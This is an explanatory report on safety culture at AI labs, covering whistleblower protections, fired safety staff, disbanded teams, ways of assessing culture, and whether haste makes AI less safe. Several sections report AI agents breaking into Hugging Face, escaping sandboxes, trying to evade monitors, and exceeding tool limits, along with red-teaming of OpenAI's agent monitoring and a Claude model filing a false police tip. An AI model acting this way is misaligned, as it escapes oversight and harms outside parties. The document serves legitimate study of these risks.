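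An unenforced threat can still keep people quiet, so the silence of those who left OpenAI before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were satisfied with its safety work. Anthropic had used similar promises in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, said the practice conflicted with its mission, and released the people who had signed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

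1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by taking away money people have earned.
2. Companies will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Companies will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public, provided that they protect trade secrets.
4. Companies will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

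The signatories wanted these promises because most whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes or other violations, and much of what worried them was legal.

OpenAI largely met the first demand by dropping its exit agreements, and it published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders can check a published policy to see, for instance, whether it covers former staff or sends complaints to the person they are about.

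The fourth demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because a rival may learn how to build the model from the same document that proves a danger. But if the company rejects the demand, it decides for itself when its own reporting channels have failed.

### What California's law protects

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects any AI employee in California who reports that a developer has broken the law, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. When nobody has broken a law, it protects reports of catastrophic risk only if they come from "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The institute finds it unclear who counts as a covered employee. An engineer who trains models and happens to notice something alarming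 may not qualify.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also gives a high threshold for the danger, which must be a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. According to the text at FindLaw, covered employees can report such a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists or outside safety groups.

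The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it lets an employee who wins a lawsuit recover legal fees. Developers must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and share reports with their directors at least every quarter. This could have helped in the hallway case, because the directors would have received the report without having to meet the right employee. But a quarter is longer than the time between OpenAI's first sighting of the message board and the break-in.

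It is uncertain whether the law would have protected an employee who reported that message board to the attorney general in May 2026. The agents had hurt nobody by then, and even the break-in probably did far less than $1 billion in damage. The employee would have had to argue that the escapes pointed to something much worse.

Reporting a breach of OpenAI's framework might have been easier, because any employee can do that. But the relevant document in California is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which mainly covers released models. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when a model might get around oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework, which covers internal models more fully. Employees therefore have the least legal help with internal models, the kind that caused the break-in.

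Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for defining covered employees narrowly and setting a high bar for what counts as an incident. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, share some of these concerns but think California could fix much of the problem by interpreting the law generously. Even then, most of Google DeepMind's staff in London would have to rely on Britain's general whistleblowing law, because SB 53 applies only to employment contracts under Californian law.

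### Washington and Brussels

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bipartisan AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress was still considering such proposals in August 2026, when Sayidali and colleagues urged it to expand them. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

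The European Union offers more to the whistleblowers it covers. Since 2 August 2026, its general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, and its AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025. The rules cover employees, former staff and contractors. They also protect someone who goes to the press if earlier reports did not lead to proper action, or if the danger to the public is imminent. This is close to the fourth demand in the 2024 letter, although the person must have reason to believe that the company broke EU law. Most people who build frontier models work in the United States, where these rules are unlikely to help them.

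### Staff who lost their jobs

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He said OpenAI told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email, which she had once needed access to for work. Their accounts are in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

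OpenAI replied that all three researchers had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. It reportedly checked their phones and found disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researchers deny sharing confidential information. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to explain what the three had shared and to promise not to fire people for passing on safety information.

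Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the evidence. Both sides could be partly right, because an honest conversation about safety can breach a strict confidentiality rule. The firings may frighten colleagues whichever side is right, because if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong, it is safest for them to avoid outside researchers altogether.

Two earlier cases are similar. In April 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had sent the board a memo about weak security. The company accused him of leaking, and he said the document he had shared contained nothing sensitive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. In all three cases the company gave a reason unrelated to the warning,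 so retaliation would be hard to prove in court.

OpenAI has since given employees a more official way to talk to outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, announced that METR, Apollo Research and two other groups would work inside the company under rules that provide for discussions with employees. A tester could then tell METR about a problem without using a private phone, though it is too early to know whether people will trust the arrangement.

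### Safety teams that closed

A safety team can carry a warning further than one employee can, so it matters that OpenAI has broken up several of them.

| Team at OpenAI | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | Launched July 2023; dissolved May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI | Closed October 2024 |
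| Mission Alignment | Explaining and promoting the company's mission | Created September 2024; disbanded February 2026 |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Launched October 2023; reportedly disbanded July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received it. The team closed after its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned. The AGI Readiness team closed when Miles Brundage, who led it, left to work on AI policy independently. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI.

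OpenAI's first head of Preparedness, Aleksander Madry, moved to other work in July 2024, after about nine months. The company was advertising for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said its research leaders now reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that both sides agree that different people within existing teams handle biological and cyber risks.

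Spreading safety staff across a company can bring them closer to the engineers they need to influence, but it can also leave nobody with an overall view of the risks or enough standing to tell the chief executive to wait. Meta made a similar change in November 2023, when it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI.

Departures alone are weak evidence that a lab ignores danger. By Kokotajlo's count, OpenAI had about 30 people working on long-term risks at the start of 2024 and about 16 by August. If a sixth of staff normally leave each year, about three of the 30 would have left by then, so the loss of about 14 needs an explanation. But the number doesn't show whether they left because they were alarmed, bored or offered more money. Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. People also move because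 they prefer a rival's strategy. Safety specialists also join OpenAI, as Scandinaro did, and staff with no safety role, such as the chief technology officer Mira Murati, left in 2024 too.

A resignation is more informative when the person describes something they asked for and did not get. Leike, for example, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which outsiders could compare with OpenAI's promise of 20 percent of its compute.

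## How is safety culture inside an AI lab assessed?

Outsiders mostly judge safety culture at AI labs by grading what the companies publish, which is a poor way to find out how people behave when a launch date is close. Companies in older industries run anonymous staff surveys, watch their staff work and collect their reports of near misses. A few outside researchers have recently had comparable access to AI labs, but have used it mainly to test technical safeguards.

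### Methods from hospitals, airlines and nuclear plants

A climate questionnaire is a list of statements that staff rate anonymously, usually on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In 2004 the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, part of the US government, released one for hospitals. It included these statements:

- "Patient safety is never sacrificed to get more work done."
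- "Staff feel like their mistakes are held against them."
- "It is just by chance that more serious mistakes don't happen around here."

The score for each statement is the percentage of favourable answers. Agreeing with the first statement is favourable, as is disagreeing with either of the others. If 120 of 200 nurses agree that their hospital never sacrifices safety, that statement scores 60 percent. An AI lab could use the same list with a few words changed.

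A company-wide survey average can hide poor results in the team that matters most. Suppose a lab has 900 employees who build and sell products and 100 who test models for dangers. If 80 percent of the product staff and 20 percent of the testers answer favourably, the lab scores 74 percent, although most of its testers are unhappy. Reporting results by team solves this, but in a team of four people nobody's answers are really anonymous.

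A survey is also useless if nobody acts on it. In 2016 Boeing surveyed employees who certified parts of its aircraft on behalf of the US aviation regulator. Brundage and colleagues recount that 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. The public learned of these results only after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

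Questionnaires can show that staff feel pressure, but interviews are better for finding out where it comes from. A good interviewer asks about a particular event, such as the last time somebody wanted to delay a launch, because inventing a convincing story about a delay is harder than reciting the official policy.

Some airlines also send trained observers into the cockpit during ordinary flights, in a programme called the Line Operations Safety Audit. The observers record the crew's errors and how the crew deal with them, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observers report. Crews may behave better while someone is watching, but that is hard to keep up for several hours. The nearest equivalent at an AI lab would be to sit in on the meetings where executives decide whether to release a model.

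Near-miss reports reveal problems before they cause an accident. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

The number of reports is hard to interpret, however. When Amy Edmondson studied hospital teams in the 1990s, she found that the better-led teams reported more medication errors, apparently because their members were less afraid to admit them. If an AI lab's staff report no near misses, the lab may be very safe, or the staff may be afraid to report them.

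The International Atomic Energy Agency advises nuclear plants to combine several of these methods, because each can mislead on its own. For example, an assessor who read only a plant's rules might give it a good mark for allowing any operator to stop work, when operators would have said in interviews that nobody dares to.

### Westrum's scale

Assessors can interpret this evidence using a scheme that the American sociologist Ron Westrum set out in a 2004 article on organisational cultures. He sorted organisations by how they handle information, especially bad news.

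| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people protect | Their own power | Their department and its rules | The organisation's mission |
| When someone brings bad news | Managers punish the messenger | Managers ignore the messenger | Managers have trained people to bring it |
| When something fails | They look for a scapegoat | They ask who broke the rules | They ask why it happened |
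| When someone has a new idea | They crush it | They treat it as a problem | They try it |

Westrum also described six ways to respond to a worrying discovery. People may silence whoever made it, isolate that person, or play the discovery down in public. They may repair only the reported fault, which Westrum called a "local fix", or look for the same fault everywhere. The sixth and best response is to investigate the underlying cause. By this standard, OpenAI's repair of one server shortly before the Hugging Face break-in was a local fix.

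A single company can fit all three columns. Its safety researchers may discuss failures openly with one another while its executives ignore their emails, so assessors need to talk to people at several levels. One incident, handled well or badly, is also too little evidence to place a whole company on the scale.

Software companies already measure something like this. DORA, a research programme run by Google, surveys software teams using statements drawn from Westrum's work. One is "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news." AI labs employ many software engineers, so they wouldn't need to write their own questionnaire.

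### The AI Safety Index

For the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains. The institute's staff first gathered evidence on 37 indicators, mostly from public documents and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026.

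Each reviewer graded the domains they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, with 4 for an A, 3 for a B and so on, and averaged them for each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

"Risk assessment" covers the tests that a company and outsiders run on the company's current models. "Current harms" covers benchmark results and issues such as privacy, serious incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities, as well as a company's monitoring of its own models.

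| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
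| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI a C in its tables but a C+ in its text. The C fits the numbers better, because OpenAI's score falls just short of the 2.3 that a C+ is worth.

The overall grade can mislead a reader who cares mainly about catastrophe. All six domains count equally, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly offsets its D+ on existential safety, where no company did better. Averaging also hides disagreement between reviewers, since three Cs produce the same result as a B, a C and a D, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

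Only one of the 37 indicators directly covers whether staff feel able to raise safety concerns. The reviewers judged it from leaders' behaviour, past incidents and third-party evidence, and none of the indicators is a survey of staff. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their whistleblowing policies. They criticised Meta most harshly, because it had a reasonable policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticising the company.

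That finding shows the advantage of a panel over a checklist, because experts can mark a company down when its conduct contradicts its documents. But they can do so only when the conduct becomes public. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture.

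The index also reflects a point of view. One indicator records whether a company answered the Future of Life Institute's own survey. Another records whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement, which the institute organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. These are only two of the 37 indicators, but several reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry. The institute quotes one of them, Stuart Russell, saying that companies plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Russell may be right, but a panel with different opinions might have graded more generously.

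### Scoring what companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management, assessed the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. They weighted the criteria differently and grouped them into four equal parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

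Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI at 33 percent. The median was 18 percent, and the Canadian company Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The researchers deliberately set a high standard and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

One criterion is that the company "has a strong risk culture". A framework can meet it by committing to build such a culture, or by including components such as risk training and safety drills. The chip maker NVIDIA scored highest, with 75 percent. Its framework describes making risk part of engineers' daily work, interviewing engineering teams about early signs of danger, and holding regular safety drills. Anthropic and xAI scored 50 percent, Google DeepMind 25, and the other eight companies 10 or less.

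The researchers gave NVIDIA 75 percent based on passages in its own framework, and did not check whether the company had ever held a drill. A company whose engineers routinely stopped unsafe work would have scored zero if its framework did not mention the practice.

The criterion also has almost no effect on the overall result. It is a third of the culture score, which is 10 percent of the governance score, which is 25 percent of the total, so it counts for about 0.8 percent of the total. NVIDIA's 75 percent on it added about 0.6 percentage points to the company's total of 16. A perfect score on all three culture criteria would add only 2.5 points.

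xAI shows how far a document can differ from other evidence. It came second of the 12 companies on culture, with 58 percent, partly because its framework says it may survey employees about important future developments in AI and promises to protect whistleblowers. Yet the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI an F for governance and found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The SaferAI researchers point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card even though its framework committed it to sharing test results.

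They also calculate that a company matching the best existing text on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. They present this as encouraging because it suggests that companies could promise much more than they do. But a company could reach that score in a week by copying those passages, without changing how anybody works, which is a weakness of the method.

Still, it makes sense to grade promises, because outsiders can hold a company to a commitment only if it is precise. California can fine large developers up to $1 million for breaking their own frameworks. The researchers therefore gave less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". This is why Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20, although the index ranks Google DeepMind above Meta.

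Anthropic and OpenAI lead both rankings, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence for the safety frameworks section of its index, although the institute's own reviewers chose the grades. SaferAI's researchers also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their study, so SaferAI was not fully independent when it scored that framework.

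### Audits with inside access

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors see information that companies do not publish. Auditors would examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making. They would assess the company as a whole, because a company can pass an audit of its best-known product while its staff use a riskier model that the auditors never saw.

The proposal's four levels of assurance differ in time, access and cost.

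| Level | Typical length | What auditors can use | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks | Access to one system, some documents and a few key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal safety documents, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Authority to examine any system or decision and interview anyone relevant | Several million dollars a year |
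| 4 | Continuous | Unannounced inspections and several independent teams trying to detect deception | Several million dollars a year |

Serious work on culture starts at the second level. Auditors would take a written rule, such as a requirement to finish certain tests before launch, and look in release checklists and records of complaints to senior staff for evidence of whether staff follow it. They would then ask people from safety, security, policy and product teams how decisions are really made. If several people separately described the same habit of cutting corners, the auditors would know where to look for weak safeguards.

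Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors examine culture and governance once or twice a year, because these change slowly. Auditors would do an extra review after a new release or a serious incident, and software would monitor systems that can change in a day. Auditors would mark a finding as out of date once the facts behind it had changed.

The paper suggests that auditors judge their findings on a five-step version of Westrum's scale, which adds "reactive" and "proactive" stages to his three. Auditors should ask whether people in the company look for hidden weaknesses before those weaknesses cause an incident. This is a demanding test, because a company can have every policy it needs and still act only after accidents.

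Even with inside access, auditors at the second level assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the parts they examine resemble the rest. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to find another way to pay auditors, and want lead auditors to own no shares in the company they examine. If a company withholds something without a good reason, auditors should assume the worst about it.

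Interviews also depend on people speaking freely, and OpenAI's staff may be more cautious after the company fired METR's technical contact. Auditors could reduce this problem by choosing the interviewees themselves and speaking to enough people that managers can't guess who said what.

### Three weeks inside OpenAI

METR has come close to some of this. For *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August 2026, studying the system that OpenAI uses to monitor the AI agents working inside the company. They could read code, internal documents and the instructions OpenAI gives to the monitoring models, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

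METR tried to estimate how much of the agents' activity OpenAI monitored and whether an agent could switch off the monitoring or get around it. It found several weaknesses that OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI has since said it repaired every weakness affecting the safeguards it actually uses, but METR has not checked this, according to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026).

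A reader of OpenAI's public documents could not have made that estimate. OpenAI could truthfully report that it monitors its agents even if a large share of their work went unmonitored. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, the exercise had the access typical of a second-level audit but the length of a first-level one.

But Rein and Kaufman assessed a monitoring system, and learned about the culture only indirectly. A gap in monitoring might exist because a manager refused to pay to fix it or because nobody had noticed it, and these explanations would imply very different things about the company. They also gave their full 61-page report only to OpenAI, and did not evaluate changes the company was making at the time.

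Anthropic had allowed a similar test a few months earlier. In March, METR (2026) reported that Rein had spent three weeks looking for flaws in part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems. Rein found several new ones there too, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The two exercises covered different systems and METR did not design them as a comparison, so the results don't show which lab is safer.

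The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how an assessor's instructions can limit what they find. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and examined how the models behaved between 26 June and 13 July. OpenAI had first seen the agents' message board in late May, before that period began, and the investigators had set out to understand the models rather than the staff. They therefore could not have explained why the May warning went no further.

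### Staff surveys and the EU's code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a climate survey at labs. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, and developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its chapter on safety and security agree to promote a "healthy risk culture". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

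The code gives several examples of a healthy risk culture. Leaders explain the company's safety framework to staff, and people can challenge decisions about serious risks. Staff who assess risks are independent enough to be unbiased, and their incentives don't reward excessive risk-taking. People use the company's internal reporting channels, and managers act on the reports.

The list also includes anonymous staff surveys. In a healthy company, staff would report that they feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the safety framework. Hospitals use similar questions. Surveys are only an example, so a lab can comply without running one, and a lab that runs one doesn't have to publish the answers.

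Neither the AI Safety Index nor the SaferAI study includes results from safety climate surveys among its measures, so publishing them would fill a gap. Labs can publish surveys of their staff, as Anthropic did in October 2026, but its findings concerned AI's abilities and effects on work and did not show whether staff felt able to ask for a delay.

Readers of a published climate survey would need to know how many people answered. Suppose 600 of a lab's 1,000 employees reply, and 80 percent of them, or 480 people, say they can speak freely. If the 400 who did not reply all feel unable to speak freely, the true figure is 48 percent, and if they all feel able to, it is 88 percent. People who distrust their managers may be especially likely to ignore the survey, so the true figure is probably below 80 percent.

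Publishing survey results could also change the answers. Staff who own shares might not want to embarrass the company, and managers might press their teams to be positive. An outside organisation could reduce these problems by running the survey itself and asking the same questions every year, so that readers could at least see whether safety culture was getting worse.

### Did the index miss the Hugging Face break-in?

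The summer 2026 index is a rare case where a rating can be compared with later events. The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI ran a broader set of tests and worked with more outside testers than its rivals. On 21 July, about seven weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during a test.

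The criticism of the index is partly fair. By 3 June, an OpenAI team had seen agents reach the internet against the rules, and employees had reportedly complained about poor monitoring. The reviewers praised OpenAI's risk assessment when the company already had problems that would contribute to the break-in. They could not have known about them, because they worked from public documents and the company's own answers.

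The reviewers could reply that they had hardly praised OpenAI. It earned a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute ranked it only slightly ahead of them. The risk assessment grade mostly reflects whether a company looks for dangerous abilities in its models, which OpenAI was doing when the break-in happened. Monitoring of a company's own models is graded under existential safety, where OpenAI received a D+.

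OpenAI also told the institute that outside testers finished their work only after OpenAI's staff had been using a model widely for some time. The institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use becomes widespread. OpenAI was the only company to disclose this timing, so its rivals may do the same or worse without outsiders knowing. A rating that relies on disclosure can therefore make a company that reports a problem look worse than one that doesn't.

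A single incident is also weak evidence about whether a ranking is right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the safest of three labs has a 10 percent chance of a serious incident in a given year and the other two have a 15 percent chance each. If exactly one lab has an incident that year, there is a 24 percent chance that lab is the safest of the three. Testing the index properly would take many more incidents, and the raters would have to record their grades before each one.

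Even then, counting incidents would not be enough, because a lab that searches hard for problems will find more of them. Recording who discovered each incident and how quickly would be more informative. By that measure, the break-in was a bad sign for OpenAI, because the victim noticed it first.

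## Does a hurried culture make AI systems less safe?

A hurried culture probably makes AI systems less safe, but nobody has measured by how much. Research in other industries links a poor safety climate to more accidents, and the inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia named schedule pressure as one of the causes. The evidence from AI consists mostly of individual incidents, many of which have other plausible causes. Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution, has had several of these incidents.

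### From pressure to harm

Haste makes AI less safe only if pressure to release a model leads staff to skip, shorten or ignore a check, a flaw goes unnoticed as a result, and that flaw harms someone. There is some evidence for each step.

| Step | Best evidence from AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure weakens the checks | OpenAI "squeezed" GPT-4o's tests for catastrophic risk into a week, and its executives reportedly put the schedule ahead of better monitoring | A comparison of hurried and unhurried launches |
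| Weak checks leave a flaw unnoticed | OpenAI had not turned on its monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in | Proof that staff would have acted on an earlier alert |
| The flaw causes harm | Agents stole data from Hugging Face | Court rulings on whether flaws in ChatGPT contributed to deaths |

Extra time makes a model safer only if the checks can find its flaws. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new model has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious flaw, and that half of all undetected flaws end up hurting someone. A full set of tests that catches 90 percent of flaws would reduce the chance of harm to 1 percent, while a hurried set that catches 60 percent would reduce it to 4 percent. But if no existing test can find the flaw, the chance stays at 10 percent however long the lab waits, unless someone uses the time to invent a better test. OpenAI's 2025 update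 to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, was close to this last case.

A hurried lab can also catch a flaw in time. Meta rushed to repair a serious weakness in Muse, its personal AI agent, immediately before launch, according to *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026). The weakness could have let a user reach sensitive databases inside Meta. Reuters separately reported a flaw that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine, the walled-off computer on which the agent works. An outside researcher found that flaw and told Meta, according to *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). A team still repairing one serious weakness just before launch has little time to look for others, though neither case shows that haste created the flaw.

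### What accident research has found

Psychologists have studied safety climate and accidents for decades, mostly in workplaces such as factories, building sites and hospitals. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues published a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 90 earlier studies. The safety climate of a whole work group had a correlation of about −0.39 with accidents and injuries, which means that groups with a better climate tended to have fewer of them. A perfect relationship would be −1. For individual workers' own impressions of the climate, the correlation was only about −0.14.

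Part of this relationship is reverse causation, because people who have just seen a colleague get hurt are likely to think worse of their managers. Jeremy Beus and colleagues tested this in a 2010 meta-analysis by separating studies that measured climate before injuries from those that measured it afterwards. An organisation's climate correlated with later injuries at about −0.24, and slightly more strongly with past injuries, at about −0.29.

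A correlation of −0.24 is modest but large enough to matter. Suppose half of all workplaces have a good climate, and half have more injuries than the typical workplace. With that correlation, 38 percent of the workplaces with a good climate would be in the high-injury half, compared with 62 percent of the others.

Surveys that measure safety climate and injuries at the same time can't establish which came first. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury* covers 5,512 Korean workers, of whom 34 percent described an unfavourable safety climate and 77 had been injured in the past year. Those injuries had already happened when the workers rated the climate.

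The role of pressure is just as hard to determine. *A Bayesian network based study* assumes that job stress damages the safety climate. In its statistical model, high stress cuts the share of workers reporting a good climate from 53 to 37 percent and raises the share having accidents from 72 to 94 percent. *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress* assumes the reverse, that a good climate reduces accidents by reducing stress. Both models fit their data, so the statistics alone don't show which is right. The two effects could also reinforce each other.

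### Columbia

An inquiry can trace a single accident from cause to effect, which a survey can't. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found that NASA had promised to launch a key part of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and that managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. In October 2002, foam hit a booster on another flight, and managers let the shuttles keep flying while engineers studied the problem. Grounding them to fix it would have put the deadline at risk. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

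The board listed schedule pressure among the organisational causes of the accident. It was more cautious about particular decisions, concluding that the deadline "may well have" subtly influenced how managers handled the two foam strikes. The investigators had NASA's emails and recordings of its meetings, and could question the managers, but they still could not be sure whether the deadline had affected anyone's judgement. Outsiders who want to prove that a deadline influenced decisions about an AI launch have much less evidence.

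The pictures might not have saved the crew, but the board thought NASA could have attempted a rescue with another shuttle if it had recognised the damage early.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Workers' fear for their own safety restrains haste in a factory, where someone who ignores a safety rule may lose a hand. That fear is weaker in an AI lab, because a researcher who skips a test is unlikely to be hurt and the people who would suffer are mostly outside the company.

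Most research on safety climate counts ordinary injuries, which are a poor guide to the risk of disasters. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. A panel led by the former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had mistaken its improving record on personal injuries for evidence that the plant itself was safe. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it treated a low rate of rude answers from its chatbot as evidence that its systems won't cause a disaster.

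NASA's engineers knew exactly which check they wanted, but AI testers often don't know what to check because nobody fully understands how a model produces its behaviour. On the other hand, a lab can correct a faulty chatbot for all its users within a day or so, while NASA had no way to repair the wing once Columbia was on its way down. The lab loses that advantage if it has published the model's weights or if an agent has already broken into somebody else's computers.

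### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. An incident was any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, setting up a message board or trying to get around monitors.

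This definition is very broad. It includes failed attempts and incidents that happened while testers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents are not known to have harmed anyone outside the labs. OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed some exceptions by then, including agents that posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online and a breach of an Australian government website.

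Mills also notes that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of tests, so a lab that repeated such tests a million times would record about 15,000 attempts. But those tests used tasks that the model could not complete without escaping, so the rate in ordinary work should be lower.

The total is therefore good evidence that the models often misbehave, but not that haste is the reason. The sources were anonymous, and neither company has published a count that could be used to compare labs, or hurried projects with unhurried ones. Altman's comment that OpenAI's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked" is more relevant to the critics' case, because a lab that builds models faster than it can investigate their failures may train the next one before it understands what went wrong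 with the last.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites. The models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, and reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token. They also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that the real-world impact was minimal.

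In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

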